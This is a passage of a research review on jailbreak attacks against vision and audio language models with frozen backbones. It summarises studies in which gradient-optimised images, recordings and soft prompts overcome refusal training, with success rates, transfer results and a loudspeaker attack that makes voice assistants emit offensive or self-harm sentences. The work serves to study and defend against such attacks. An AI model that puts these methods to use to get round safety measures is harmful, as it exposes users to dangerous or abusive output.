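If a few added vectors can undo refusal training, it matters whether they teach the model something or only bring out what it had already learned. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, approach this through attention, the step in each layer where every position collects information from other positions. A position gives each of the others a weight, and the weights add up to one. The output at position $i$, written $t_i$, is a sum of vectors computed from the positions, multiplied by those weights. Now put one trained vector in front of the input, and suppose that it draws a share $a_i$ of the attention. The output becomes

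$$t_i' = a_i\,v + (1 - a_i)\,t_i$$

where $v$ depends only on the trained vector. For example, if a position divides its attention 60 to 40 between two words and the added vector draws half of it, the words receive 30 and 20. The ratio is still three to two. Within that layer, the added vector cannot make the model look at a different word. It can only push the output in a fixed direction, more strongly at some positions than at others. Fine-tuning can change the ratio, because it changes the weights that produce it.

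Petrov and colleagues tested this with small transformers. They trained one to sort digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning then taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning never produced a correct answer. They trained another on four tasks without indicating in the input which one to perform, and it performed each about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix then made it perform a chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two skills the model had already learned, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a new counting task. With the same number of trained parameters, a low-rank adapter learned the counting task with 92% accuracy and a prefix scored 0%.

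Complying with a harmful request seems more like choosing among known tasks than like learning a new one, such as counting. A chat model has learned both to answer questions and to refuse some of them, so the soft prompt only needs to make answering more likely than refusing. This would explain why soft prompts did as well as fine-tuning against Llama 2's refusals, even though fine-tuning is generally more powerful. It also fits the Harry Potter test, where the right answers must still have been somewhere in the weights. From the success of adversarial text prompts, Petrov and colleagues infer that current alignment methods "just mask the undesirable skills rather than removing them". If so, freezing a backbone preserves those skills as well as the training that masks them.

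The theory is limited because the fixed ratio holds only within one layer. The push from that layer changes the input to the next, where attention can then shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the view that prefix tuning leaves attention unchanged. It measured large changes in attention patterns, which grew with the length of the prefix. This result is compatible with the theory, because a longer prefix can draw attention away from the whole input without changing the ratios within it. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* also found that these changes did not make prefix tuning perform well.

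A more serious gap is that Petrov and colleagues analysed soft prompts placed before the user's text, whereas Schwinn and colleagues placed theirs after the request. The model can process a soft token differently depending on the request that comes before it. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether this makes such tokens more powerful. They also note that their toy models may be a poor guide to large ones.

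Other work supports the general idea that fixed weights limit what a soft prompt can teach. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. No soft prompt could make it predict optimally when each coin had one of just two biases. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions about its weights, a single-layer transformer cannot learn some very small datasets through prompt tuning. The proof uses two examples that share a token, so the model's output for one restricts its possible outputs for the other.

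Other proofs seem to point the other way. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer that can carry out any computation if it receives the right typed prompt. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), explains how the first result fits with the earlier limits. The prefix stores the function's values at many points and the input attends to the nearest ones, which leaves the ratios of attention within the input unchanged.

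Besides weights that ordinary training is unlikely to produce, this requires very long prefixes. For inputs on a sphere of dimension $m$ and an allowed error $\varepsilon$, the length in the proof grows as

$$\varepsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$$

so with $m = 8$, halving the error multiplies the length by $2^{378}$. A better proof might need less. As things stand, the result shows what a specially built transformer could do and leaves open what a soft prompt can do to a model like Llama.

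These limits all apply to a soft prompt that has to handle many different inputs. An attack tailored to one request only has to produce one reply, which is much easier. Petrov and colleagues found that the 32,000 single-token prompts of LLaMA-7B led to 24,426 different continuations, while adjusting one soft token gave at least 46,812. Kuratov and colleagues got a model to reproduce whole passages from a single vector. An attacker could in principle make a frozen model recite almost anything this way, but would already need to have the text. A universal attack is more worrying because the same soft prompt works for many requests, and the details of each answer have to come from the model. On this theory, a universal attack can bring out dangerous knowledge that the model already has but would struggle to add a skill that it lacks.

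### From free vectors to sound

A text interface gives users no way to enter the optimised vectors that embedding attacks use. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced their vectors with the nearest real embeddings, the attack stopped working. Embedding attacks could still help indirectly, because Llama 2 under a universal attack would write text jailbreaks, which succeeded for 43.6% of unseen requests. But creating the vectors requires control of a running copy of the model, and anyone with that control could fine-tune the refusals away instead. For text models, embedding attacks are mostly a more efficient way to do what open weights already allow.

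An audio encoder gives outsiders some of this influence, because anyone whose voice or music reaches the microphone affects the vectors that enter the backbone, without access to the weights or the computer that runs them. Outsiders can only move the vectors indirectly and within the reachable set, whereas Schwinn and colleagues could move theirs anywhere. For the same backbone, request and number of input positions, the most effective sound can therefore work no better than the most effective freely chosen vectors, and may work much worse.

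## What did adversarial images show about frozen backbones?

Researchers attacked chat models through images before they tried sound. The image systems have the same parts as the audio systems, except that the encoder takes a picture instead of a recording. In mid-2023, Carlini and colleagues tried both text and image attacks on chat models. The text attacks mostly failed, but the image attacks succeeded every time.

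### Text attacks that missed known solutions

In the text experiments, the attacker used two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to change up to 30 tokens of a conversation and try to make the model produce a toxic phrase. Neither method succeeded more than 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had no chat or safety training. On these figures alone, Vicuna's training looks like a good defence.

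But an attack can fail to find a harmful input either because none exists or because the attack searches poorly. To distinguish these explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. For example, a model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but a few unusual preceding texts lead to something else. The team used brute force to try vast numbers of preceding texts and recorded those that produced a rare continuation. They then tested whether each attack could find any text with the same effect. Brute force solves every case by construction, but ARCA solved only 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

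When a search method misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure to find any in a model is weak evidence that the model is robust. Some of Vicuna's apparent robustness was therefore a failure of search. The tests cannot show how much, because the team ran them only on GPT-2, where brute force was feasible, and the rare continuations they targeted were harmless. The results showed that the search methods were weak, but not that any text input would make Vicuna produce harmful output.

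Text attacks soon improved, as the team had conjectured. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, credit Zou and colleagues with showing that gradients can guide a search for text suffixes that bypass refusals, even on closed models not used in the search. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, tried a ready-made suffix of this kind on four newer models. The suffix drew unsafe replies to 24–40% of harmful requests, compared with 2–19% without it. But automated text attacks still failed against the protected Llama 3 in 2024 tests by Schwinn and colleagues.

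### Frozen and trained models compared

For the image experiments, Carlini and colleagues followed the gradient from the model's reply all the way back to the pixels. This is the same search as for a soft prompt $s$, with one restriction:

$$s = c(v)$$

Here $v$ is a picture and $c$ is the encoder followed by the connector, so the search can use only vectors that some picture produces. Even with this restriction, the attack success rate was 100% on all four models.

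Of MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, MiniGPT-4 is the clearest case of a frozen backbone. In *MiniGPT-4* (2023), Zhu, Chen and colleagues froze both the image encoder and Vicuna and trained only a linear layer between them, whose output they call a "soft prompt". Carlini's team says part of the Q-Former, which condenses the encoder's output, was also trained, but Vicuna is frozen in both accounts. LLaVA's developers froze the encoder but trained the language model along with the connector. LLaMA-Adapter falls in between. The original version froze all of LLaMA and added 1.2 million parameters, according to *LLaMA-Adapter V2* (2023). The second version trains about 14 million, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

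| Model | Language model during image training | Attack success rate | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Instruct) | Frozen | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | Frozen | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | Frozen apart from a small trained part | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |
| LLaVA | Trained | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |

Distortion is the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values between the starting image, which was random noise, and the image that worked. LLaVA needed about a third as much distortion as MiniGPT-4. (The paper's caption calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, but the means differ by a factor of three to five.) LLaVA is the only one of the four models whose developers trained the whole language model, so a reader could take the table as evidence that freezing helps.

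Comparing these models is poor evidence about the effect of freezing, because they differ in much else. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA use different image encoders and training data. MiniGPT-4 also compresses each picture into 32 vectors, while LLaVA passes the encoder's features directly through a linear layer. The choice of encoder alone can matter. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared four encoders attached to the same Vicuna and found clear differences in accuracy under weak attacks, which shrank under stronger ones. A model may also need a larger distortion because it relies less on pictures. LLaMA-Adapter needed the largest changes, and its second version is known for weak image understanding. To isolate the effect of freezing, researchers would have to build the same system twice, with the same encoder, connector and data, and train the backbone in only one of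 them.

Freezing did not stop any of the attacks. The success rates matter more than the distortion figures because an attacker who can submit any picture does not need to keep the change small.

### Toxic words and harmful answers

The 100% figure comes from an easy test. Carlini and colleagues started from harmless conversations and counted a success if the reply contained the chosen toxic phrase. In one reply that passed this test in the text experiments, the model swore at the user and then explained that it was joking. Making a model swear shows control over its output, but getting a useful answer to a dangerous request is harder. With an adversarial image, a model did answer a question about getting away with murder that it refused without the image, but the team called the answer "rather poor advice".

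A paper posted shortly before theirs, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to measuring refusals. The researchers worked mainly with MiniGPT-4 and also attacked InstructBLIP, which also has a frozen Vicuna. They optimised one picture to make hateful sentences more likely, using just 66 of them, and then showed it only to MiniGPT-4, with 40 harmful requests not used in the optimisation. They read ten replies to each request themselves. For comparison, they also optimised a piece of text that took up as many input positions as the picture.

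| Harmful replies from MiniGPT-4 | Ordinary picture | Adversarial picture | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The first column shows that MiniGPT-4's refusals were already weak without the adversarial image. Vicuna learned from conversations with ChatGPT, so it picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals without any dedicated safety training. The image weakened those refusals much further. Qi and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, whose developers had trained it specifically to refuse. On a standard set of prompts that invite toxic continuations, an adversarial image raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%. That increase was larger than for either frozen Vicuna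 system, but the rate started much lower and ended lower.

The adversarial image did better than the adversarial text in every category, even though the text search used about 12 times as much computation. Qi's team cautions that better text searches may narrow the gap.

The more surprising result is that the effect spread to new subjects. The 66 sentences insulted two social groups and humanity in general, yet the picture also raised compliance with requests for disinformation and for help with crimes. A few dozen insults are very unlikely to have taught Vicuna how to write medical disinformation, so it could probably do so already. The team modelled the attack on prompt tuning, and the result fits Petrov and colleagues' account of soft prompts, in which added vectors are good at selecting behaviour that the model already has.

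### One picture for many requests

Rahmatullaev and colleagues repeated the idea on newer models with a larger benchmark, SafeBench, which covers 23 kinds of risk. They optimised one picture per model and presented it with every request. In the more successful of their two versions, the results were:

| Model | Request alone | Request with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 93.4% |
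| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 87.3% |

The Llama row is the most relevant to freezing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, says the developers put in the instruction-tuned weights and kept them frozen while fine-tuning the image parts, "to maintain text-only performance". Ashoori and Bergmann report in *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* that the released vision models also leave the base language model's parameters unchanged. The system therefore combines a strictly frozen backbone with refusal training, unlike the open audio models that Yang and colleagues tested. Typed requests alone, where the guarantee of freezing applies, succeeded 2.9% of the time. Adding one fixed picture raised this to 65.0% with the same backbone weights.

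For Llama 3.2, Meta added cross-attention layers instead of using soft tokens. These layers let the text positions collect information from the image partway through the network, so the failure is not limited to systems that place foreign vectors in the input sequence. However, Llama 3.2's rate of 65.0% is the lowest of the four. Freezing might have contributed to that, but so might the larger backbone, the different connector or better refusal training.

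These percentages come from Llama Guard, an automated judge that read each reply without the request. It could therefore flag a reply that does not answer the question, or miss one that is harmful only in context. The team compared it with a more resource-intensive procedure on the benchmark's own image-and-text queries. Llama Guard counted 16.1% of attacks on Phi as successful, while the other procedure counted 3.8%. For LLaVA, the figures were 28.9% and 38.4%. Such errors would change the ranking of the models but could not account for increases of 60 points or more. The comparison with the text suffix is less reliable, because the suffix came from other models while each picture was optimised on the model it attacked. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier gradient-based images also transferred poorly.

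Developers now freeze far larger backbones than any of these. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, added image input to GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters, by training a connector with 50 million. At the input, the average image vector had a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the average text vector. Through the frozen layers, that similarity rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. The researchers measured how well the system understood pictures, not whether it refused harmful requests, so it remains unknown whether a backbone of this size resists adversarial images better than a smaller one.

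### Access to the encoder alone

All the image attacks so far needed white-box access to the whole system. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) needed access only to the image encoder, CLIP, which is public and shared by many systems. They adjusted pictures until the encoder's output closely matched its output for a picture of something harmful, then paired them with typed questions that were harmless on their own. Three people judged the replies. The best version of the attack had an average success rate of 87.0% on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

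Unlike the earlier attacks, this one gives the backbone nearly the same vectors as the harmful picture itself would, so they are normal input for an image system. The models answered because their refusals did not cover dangerous subjects shown in pictures. When the team instead made images to match CLIP's vectors for harmful text, the success rate fell below 1%. CLIP places pictures and text in separate regions, and the team suspects that the vectors of these images were too far from those of real pictures for the models to interpret. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore not enough for an input to bypass refusals.

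Zini and colleagues tested encoder-only attacks on four newer open models, in which the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. At least 93% of attempts made a model misdescribe a picture. Making a model describe a specific different picture was much harder, with success rates from under 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% on Granite-Vision. The experiment did not involve refusals, but it suggests that the control an attacker gains through the encoder alone varies greatly between systems.

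### From pictures to sound

The main argument also applies to audio, because the attack needs only a continuous input and a gradient that runs from the reply back to that input, and frozen speech systems have both. In 2023, Qi and colleagues conjectured that similar attacks exist for audio, and Carlini and colleagues warned that adding audio could bring new vulnerabilities. Llama 3 handles speech much as it handles vision, with a speech encoder and an adapter trained around an unchanged language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a safety test on ordinary recordings, in which fewer than 1% of the English ones turned a harmless input into a toxic reply. That result does not establish safety against optimised audio, since Vicuna also looked safe until someone optimised an image to attack it.

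The numbers from these image experiments cannot be applied to audio, because a distance between pixel values has no direct equivalent for recordings and a success rate on images is not an estimate of the rate on sound. An image file can reach the model exactly as the attacker made it, although Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that rounding pixel values when saving a file could break an attack. A sound played in a room first passes through a loudspeaker, the air and a microphone. In the image experiments, the request was also typed beside the picture, whereas a voice assistant may receive everything as sound.

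The encoders were also trained on different tasks, CLIP on matching pictures with captions and Whisper on transcribing and translating speech. Whisper may discard details that an attack would need, or keep others that have no counterpart in pictures, so the reachable set of a speech system could be smaller or larger than that of an image system with the same backbone.

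## How often do adversarial sounds overcome refusals?

About a year after the image attacks, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues at Amazon (2024) tried the same approach on speech in *SpeechGuard*. They attached an audio encoder to several text models and trained the combined systems to answer ordinary spoken questions and refuse harmful ones. With white-box access, they then adjusted recordings of harmful questions to try to make the models answer. The attack worked on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had at first handled safely.

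### Recordings that the models had refused

The team began with 390 harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading text models both declined to answer. Fifteen people read them aloud. Each question exists at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings of 180 questions. For each speech model, the researchers counted only the recordings that had drawn a safe and relevant reply, usually a refusal, before the attack. An attack succeeded if another language model, Claude 2.1, judged the new reply both unsafe and relevant. This test is stricter than the keyword list in the first embedding experiments because it does not count nonsense or changes of subject as successes.

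| Speech model | Backbone alone, typed: safe replies | Speech model before the attack: safe replies | Attack success rate | Random noise, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 1.1% | 97.5% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| S-FlanT5, first trained to transcribe | 1.1% | 97.5% | 95.2% | 2.8% |
| S-Mistral | 3.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| S-Mistral-FT | 63.9% | 83.9% | 97.0% | 7.3% |

Peri and colleagues call the changes to the recordings barely perceptible. On average, the speech had more than a million times the energy of the sound that the attack added. Random noise rarely overcame refusals, even when it had over a thousand times the energy of the adversarial change and the researchers counted a success in any of three tries. Poor sound quality therefore cannot explain the results, which depend on the particular change computed from the gradient.

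These success rates are cumulative, like those in the embedding experiments. The search stopped at the first reply judged harmful, so one wrong label among many could count a recording as a success. Claude's labels also matched the researchers' own only fairly well, with an F1 score above 80%, where 100% means perfect agreement. In a later test of a noise-based defence, the undefended rates for the same four models were three or four points lower than these, at 90.3% to 93.9%. The exact rates are uncertain, but errors of this size would not change the main result.

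### Whose refusals gave way?

In all four speech models, the team trained convolution layers and low-rank adapters but kept the backbone's original weights fixed, so the backbones are frozen only in the looser sense.

The low-rank adapters and connector supplied nearly all the refusals in three of the four models. The language models underneath, Flan-T5 and Mistral, had no dedicated safety training. Given the harmful questions as text, they gave safe and relevant replies to 1.1% and 3.9% of them, respectively. After training on spoken examples that included refusals, the speech models built on them reached 97.5% and 81.1%. Because the frozen weights produced almost no refusals on their own, the attacks on these three models mainly show that refusals learned through the adapters and connector can fail.

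S-Mistral-FT comes closest to testing whether a speech model inherits refusals from its frozen backbone. The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on written safety examples, which raised its rate of safe and relevant replies to typed questions to 63.9%. They then froze the fine-tuned model and added speech. The attack succeeded on about 293 of the 302 recordings that S-Mistral-FT had handled safely, or 97.0%, compared with 96.6% for S-Mistral, whose backbone had no such training. Refusal training in the backbone gave no measurable protection here, although a small benefit would be hard to detect with both rates so close to 100%.

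The attack also needed fewer steps on both Mistral models than on the Flan-T5 models, where most successes took up to twice as long. The size and design of the two backbones may explain this difference. The source of the refusals does not, because S-Mistral's refusals, like the Flan-T5 models', came almost entirely from the added parts.

S-Mistral-FT is still an imperfect test, because its low-rank adapters also learned from spoken refusals. Before the attack, it replied safely 20 percentage points more often than its backbone did to typed questions, so some of its refusals were new. Leaving general instructions out of the speech training data raised the rate of safe and relevant replies from 83.9% to 91.9% and lowered the share of harmless questions that the model answered helpfully from 81% to 54%, even though the backbone's original weights were the same in both cases. Peri and colleagues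 acknowledge that they did only limited work on speech models with safety-trained text backbones.

### Eight models under one attack

*AUDIOJAILBREAK*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, allows a wider comparison because it tests attacks on eight publicly available models that take continuous audio input. In the main experiment, the attacker controls the whole recording and wants a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, tried each adversarial recording ten times, and used a classifier from the HarmBench project to judge whether each reply was harmful. They made less effort than the Amazon team to keep the changes to the audio quiet.

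They report the average success rate per try and the share of requests for which at least one of the ten tries worked. Both rates sensibly exclude requests that had already succeeded without an attack, but this leaves very few requests for some models. The published percentages are consistent with 3 remaining requests for SALMONN, 8 for Qwen-Audio and 13 for BLSP. For example, BLSP's 69.2% is 9 out of 13.

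The next table groups the models by what happened to the backbone during audio training, and adds the four from *SpeechGuard*. The ranges cover five versions of the attack by Chen and colleagues. The number of requests counted is for the basic version and is inferred from the percentages. For the *SpeechGuard* models, the last column gives the cumulative rate.

| Model | Original backbone weights | Tests counted | Average per try | At least one success |
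|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | Frozen | 13 of 50 | 69.2–92.0% | 69.2–92.0% |
| SALMONN | Fixed, with low-rank adapters | 3 of 50 | 84.1–100% | 92.0–100% |
| S-FlanT5 (two versions) | Fixed, with low-rank adapters | 351 of 360 | Not reported | 93.4%, 95.2% |
| S-Mistral | Fixed, with low-rank adapters | 292 of 360 | Not reported | 96.6% |
| S-Mistral-FT | Fixed, with low-rank adapters | 302 of 360 | Not reported | 97.0% |
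| Qwen-Audio | Frozen, then trained | 8 of 50 | 72.5–90.0% | 87.5–100% |
| LLaSM | Frozen, then trained | About 40 of 50 | 62.5–86.1% | 75.0–98.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Trained | 50 of 50 | 67.5–94.4% | 75.0–96.0% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Trained | 28 of 50 | 46.4–64.0% | 46.4–64.0% |
| Mini-Omni | Not stated by Chen and colleagues | 40 of 50 | 40.3–57.8% | 67.5–88.0% |
| Mini-Omni2 | Not stated by Chen and colleagues | 23 of 50 | 44.3–51.0% | 70.0–86.0% |

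LLaSM is an early model for spoken Chinese and English. Shu, Dong and colleagues (*LLaSM*, 2023) first trained its connector on transcription while keeping its language model, a Chinese version of Llama 2, frozen. They then trained both parts on spoken conversations.

The table shows no clear benefit from freezing. BLSP, the only strictly frozen model, has rates similar to Qwen2-Audio, whose backbone the developers trained. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, both trained, differ more from each other than from some of the frozen models. But the models also have different backbones, encoders and training data, and some had few refusals to begin with, so the table cannot show that freezing has no effect.

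Chen's team also ran the attack on all 520 requests in AdvBench. The results were broadly similar, with average rates per try of 73.1% to 86.2% for BLSP and 54.1% to 62.5% for LLaMA-Omni. SALMONN's high rates are weak evidence about refusals because its percentages suggest that, even on this larger set, they were based on only about 53 requests that had failed without an attack.

### BLSP and the frozen case

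BLSP is the clearest example of freezing in the table because its developers trained only the connector. Judged only on that, it would be the best available test of whether a model with a frozen backbone still refuses under attack.

However, BLSP seems to have refused few requests in plain speech. If only 13 of the 50 requests counted, the other 37 had already succeeded without an adversarial sound. This is plausible because the backbone was not Meta's safety-trained chat version of Llama 2.

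Some of the 13 failures may not have been refusals either. When Wang and colleagues asked BLSP to repeat clean recordings of people reading aloud, it got about one word in ten wrong, and on recorded talks it got nearly one in four wrong. A model that misrecognizes a harmful request may give a harmless answer without refusing. If an attack then produces a harmful answer, it may have helped the model recognize the request, or replaced the request, without overcoming a refusal.

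BLSP therefore shows that an attacker can use sound to make a strictly frozen backbone give harmful answers it did not give before. We can conclude much less about a frozen backbone with strong refusals.

### Was LLaMA-Omni really the most resistant?

Chen and colleagues report that their attack did worst against LLaMA-Omni, and suggest that the strict safety training of its Llama backbone is the reason. LLaMA-Omni's developers did not freeze that backbone, so the result does not show that freezing a backbone protects against the attack.

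The ranking also depends on how success is measured. LLaMA-Omni has the lowest rate of at least one success in ten tries, but both Mini-Omni models were harder to break on a typical single try. LLaMA-Omni's single-try and ten-try rates are identical, which suggests that it gave essentially the same reply each time, so repeating the attack didn't help. The Mini-Omni models vary their replies, and their rates rise to between 67.5% and 88.0% with ten tries. In four of the five versions, a single try was more likely to succeed against LLaMA-Omni than against Mini-Omni, by as much as 17.5 points.

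Safety training is also a doubtful explanation because LLaMA-Omni rarely refused spoken requests from the same AdvBench collection in the VoiceBench tests. Yet 28 of the 50 requests in the basic version of Chen's experiment failed without an attack. Many of those failures were probably weak answers rather than refusals, unless different voices or judges explain the gap.

LLaMA-Omni's apparent resistance to the attack may be partly due to the style of its answers. According to the *LLaMA-Omni* paper, the developers rewrote the model's training data to suit spoken conversation. The HarmBench classifier does not count vague or very short replies as harmful, so a model that answers briefly could look resistant even when it has not refused.

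Peri and colleagues left LLaSM out of their comparison because they found it insufficiently safe to begin with, but Chen's percentages imply that around 40 of the 50 requests failed without an attack. The two teams used different requests and judges. Still, a request can fail in many ways other than being refused.

The strongest evidence in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* comes from Qwen2-Audio. All 50 requests appear to have failed before the attack, and the basic version of the attack then succeeded on 83.6% of tries. That is close to the 82.9% Peng and colleagues measured for optimised audio on the same model. But Qwen2-Audio's developers trained the backbone, so this result is also of little use for judging the effect of freezing.

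### Jailbreak texts read aloud

The optimised recordings succeeded far more often than most of the text jailbreaks that Chen and colleagues converted to speech. They tried five established text methods on three models that process audio directly. The spoken attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time on average, compared with 42.7% when they typed the same kinds of attack. Several of the spoken attacks still worked on a system that transcribes speech first, because its language model received nearly the same text as in the typed attacks.

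Many of the spoken versions were too long, so stronger refusals are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. One method produced recordings that averaged more than two minutes, while a common speech encoder accepts only 30 seconds. Another method relied partly on punctuation, which a synthetic voice cannot pronounce. The attacks might work better with shorter text or on a model that accepts longer recordings. One text jailbreak, for example, nearly always worked on Freeze-Omni when read aloud.

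### Using one sound more than once

All the rates so far come from recordings that were each made for one request and one model. A recording that worked for many requests would be easier to use, because the attacker could prepare it once. The two studies' evidence on such recordings differs sharply.

The Amazon team took changes that had worked on one question and added them to recordings of other questions. It counted a success if any of ten such changes worked, but the success rates were only 5.1% to 8.2%, similar to those for random noise. The team had designed each change for a single question, and had to cut or repeat the changes to fit recordings of different lengths.

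Chen's team optimised each change on several requests at once and then tested it on other requests. The table gives the average success rate per try for the basic version of the attack.

| Model | Made for one request | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 69.2% | 30.0% |
| SALMONN | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-Audio | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaSM | 85.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.6% | 32.0% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 53.6% | 37.1% |
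| Mini-Omni | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 48.7% | 50.9% |

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* says in its introduction that universal attacks of this kind succeed at least 87% of the time. That figure fits Qwen-Audio but not the eight models as a group. On six of them, the average success rate per try was between 30.0% and 50.9%. The other two, Qwen-Audio and SALMONN, had the fewest requests left to count. A universal perturbation can clearly work on several models, but on most of the eight it failed in at least half of the tries.

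Transfer to other models was weaker still in *SpeechGuard*. Recordings made for one of the four in-house models succeeded on another between 0% and 19.5% of the time, averaging about 8%. The models built on Mistral were easier targets. All four had the same encoder and similar training data, which should have helped the attack. Recordings made for two of these models succeeded 6.3% and 10.4% of the time on SpeechGPT, an outside model that uses discrete audio tokens. Random noise succeeded about 20% of the time with three tries, so there is no sign that the adversarial changes themselves carried over.

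*AUDIOJAILBREAK* reports a wider spread. Recordings made for other models succeeded 23.1% to 53.9% of the time on BLSP, 10.7% to 28.6% on LLaMA-Omni, and no more than 1.8% on an average try on Qwen2-Audio. BLSP's rates represent only three to seven requests, so its vulnerability to transfer may have more to do with weak refusals than with its frozen backbone. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights are not public, never gave a harmful answer in these transfer tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that its safety training and separate input and output filters were responsible.

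### Adding sound after someone else speaks

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* also reports success rates close to 100% for an attacker with less control. A person asks a voice assistant a harmless question, and the attacker plays a sound afterwards, without knowing in advance what the person will say. With sounds made for individual questions, the attack succeeded on every try against seven of the eight models and on 86% to 89% of tries against LLaSM.

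In the main tests, an attack succeeded if the model began its reply with one fixed sentence, a rude refusal to answer. These figures therefore don't measure how often the model gave dangerous information it would normally refuse to provide. In effect, the attack made the assistant useless and offensive to the person asking the question. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training rarely covers this situation. They also point out that producing one fixed phrase is easier than writing detailed harmful instructions.

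The distinction resembles the one in the image experiments, where it was easier to make a model repeat a toxic phrase than to get useful help with a crime. On Qwen-Audio alone, Chen's team also tried eight other fixed sentences, including insults, false medical claims and encouragement of self-harm. The model produced them on 88.6% to 100% of tries. Some of these sentences could seriously hurt a listener, so the attack matters even though it reveals no hidden knowledge. But its success rate isn't comparable to the 69% or 83% for harmful answers, because it measures something different.

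The lesser-control attack also transferred to GPT-4o-Audio. At least one of ten tries produced the fixed sentence for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on which model supplied the sound. No transferred attack had produced a harmful answer from GPT-4o-Audio, which again suggests that getting a harmful answer is much harder than getting a fixed sentence.

Chen and colleagues also tested some sounds through a loudspeaker. When the attacker controlled the whole recording, the attack on Qwen-Audio worked at least once in ten tries for 88% of requests (probably seven of eight) at two metres. When the attacker added sound afterwards, average success per try across the eight models fell from 66–84% at one metre to 22–44% at three metres. For six of the models, the gap in per-try success between any two is exactly the same at every distance, which would be a strange coincidence in separate measurements.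 The fall with distance is believable, but the comparison between models deserves little weight.

### The comparison that neither study makes

Neither BLSP nor S-Mistral-FT is a clean audio equivalent of Llama 3.2's image system, which has a strictly frozen backbone with refusal training. BLSP's backbone is strictly frozen but has little or no refusal training. S-Mistral-FT's backbone has refusal training, but low-rank adapters changed how the backbone responded.

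As with images, a direct test of freezing would compare two systems that share a safety-trained language model and differ only in whether developers froze that model or trained it further. Researchers would run the same attack on both, using requests that both systems refused in ordinary speech, and read the replies to separate refusals from misunderstandings and vague answers. A third version with low-rank adapters would show whether small additions behave more like freezing or full training. Neither Peri and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues made this comparison.

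*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (November 2026) tests attacks on CLAP, a model that matches sounds with written descriptions. The attack tries to make CLAP match a sound to a chosen wrong label. The researchers fine-tuned CLAP five separate times, since a changed model might resist the attack, but the success rate fell only from 86.4% to 82.1%. This suggests that ordinary further training is a poor defence for an audio encoder. However, CLAP does not write answers or refuse requests, so the result cannot show whether training a language model's weights would make its refusals more or less robust than freezing them.

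One frozen system that refuses a spoken request and then complies with an altered recording is enough to show that freezing does not guarantee safety. The published audio results support this claim, although BLSP refused few requests even before the audio was altered. They do not establish whether freezing makes refusals weaker or slightly stronger, because that would require the missing comparison between a matched pair of systems.

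## Does one adversarial sound work across requests, models and rooms?

An attacker who cannot build a separate sound for each request needs one that works on many requests. An attacker who cannot see a model's weights needs a sound that works on models other than the one it was built on, and an attacker who cannot send a digital file needs a sound that still works when a loudspeaker plays it in a room. A sound can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Researchers have reused sounds across requests far more successfully than across models, and they have tried few of them in real rooms.

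### One sound for many requests

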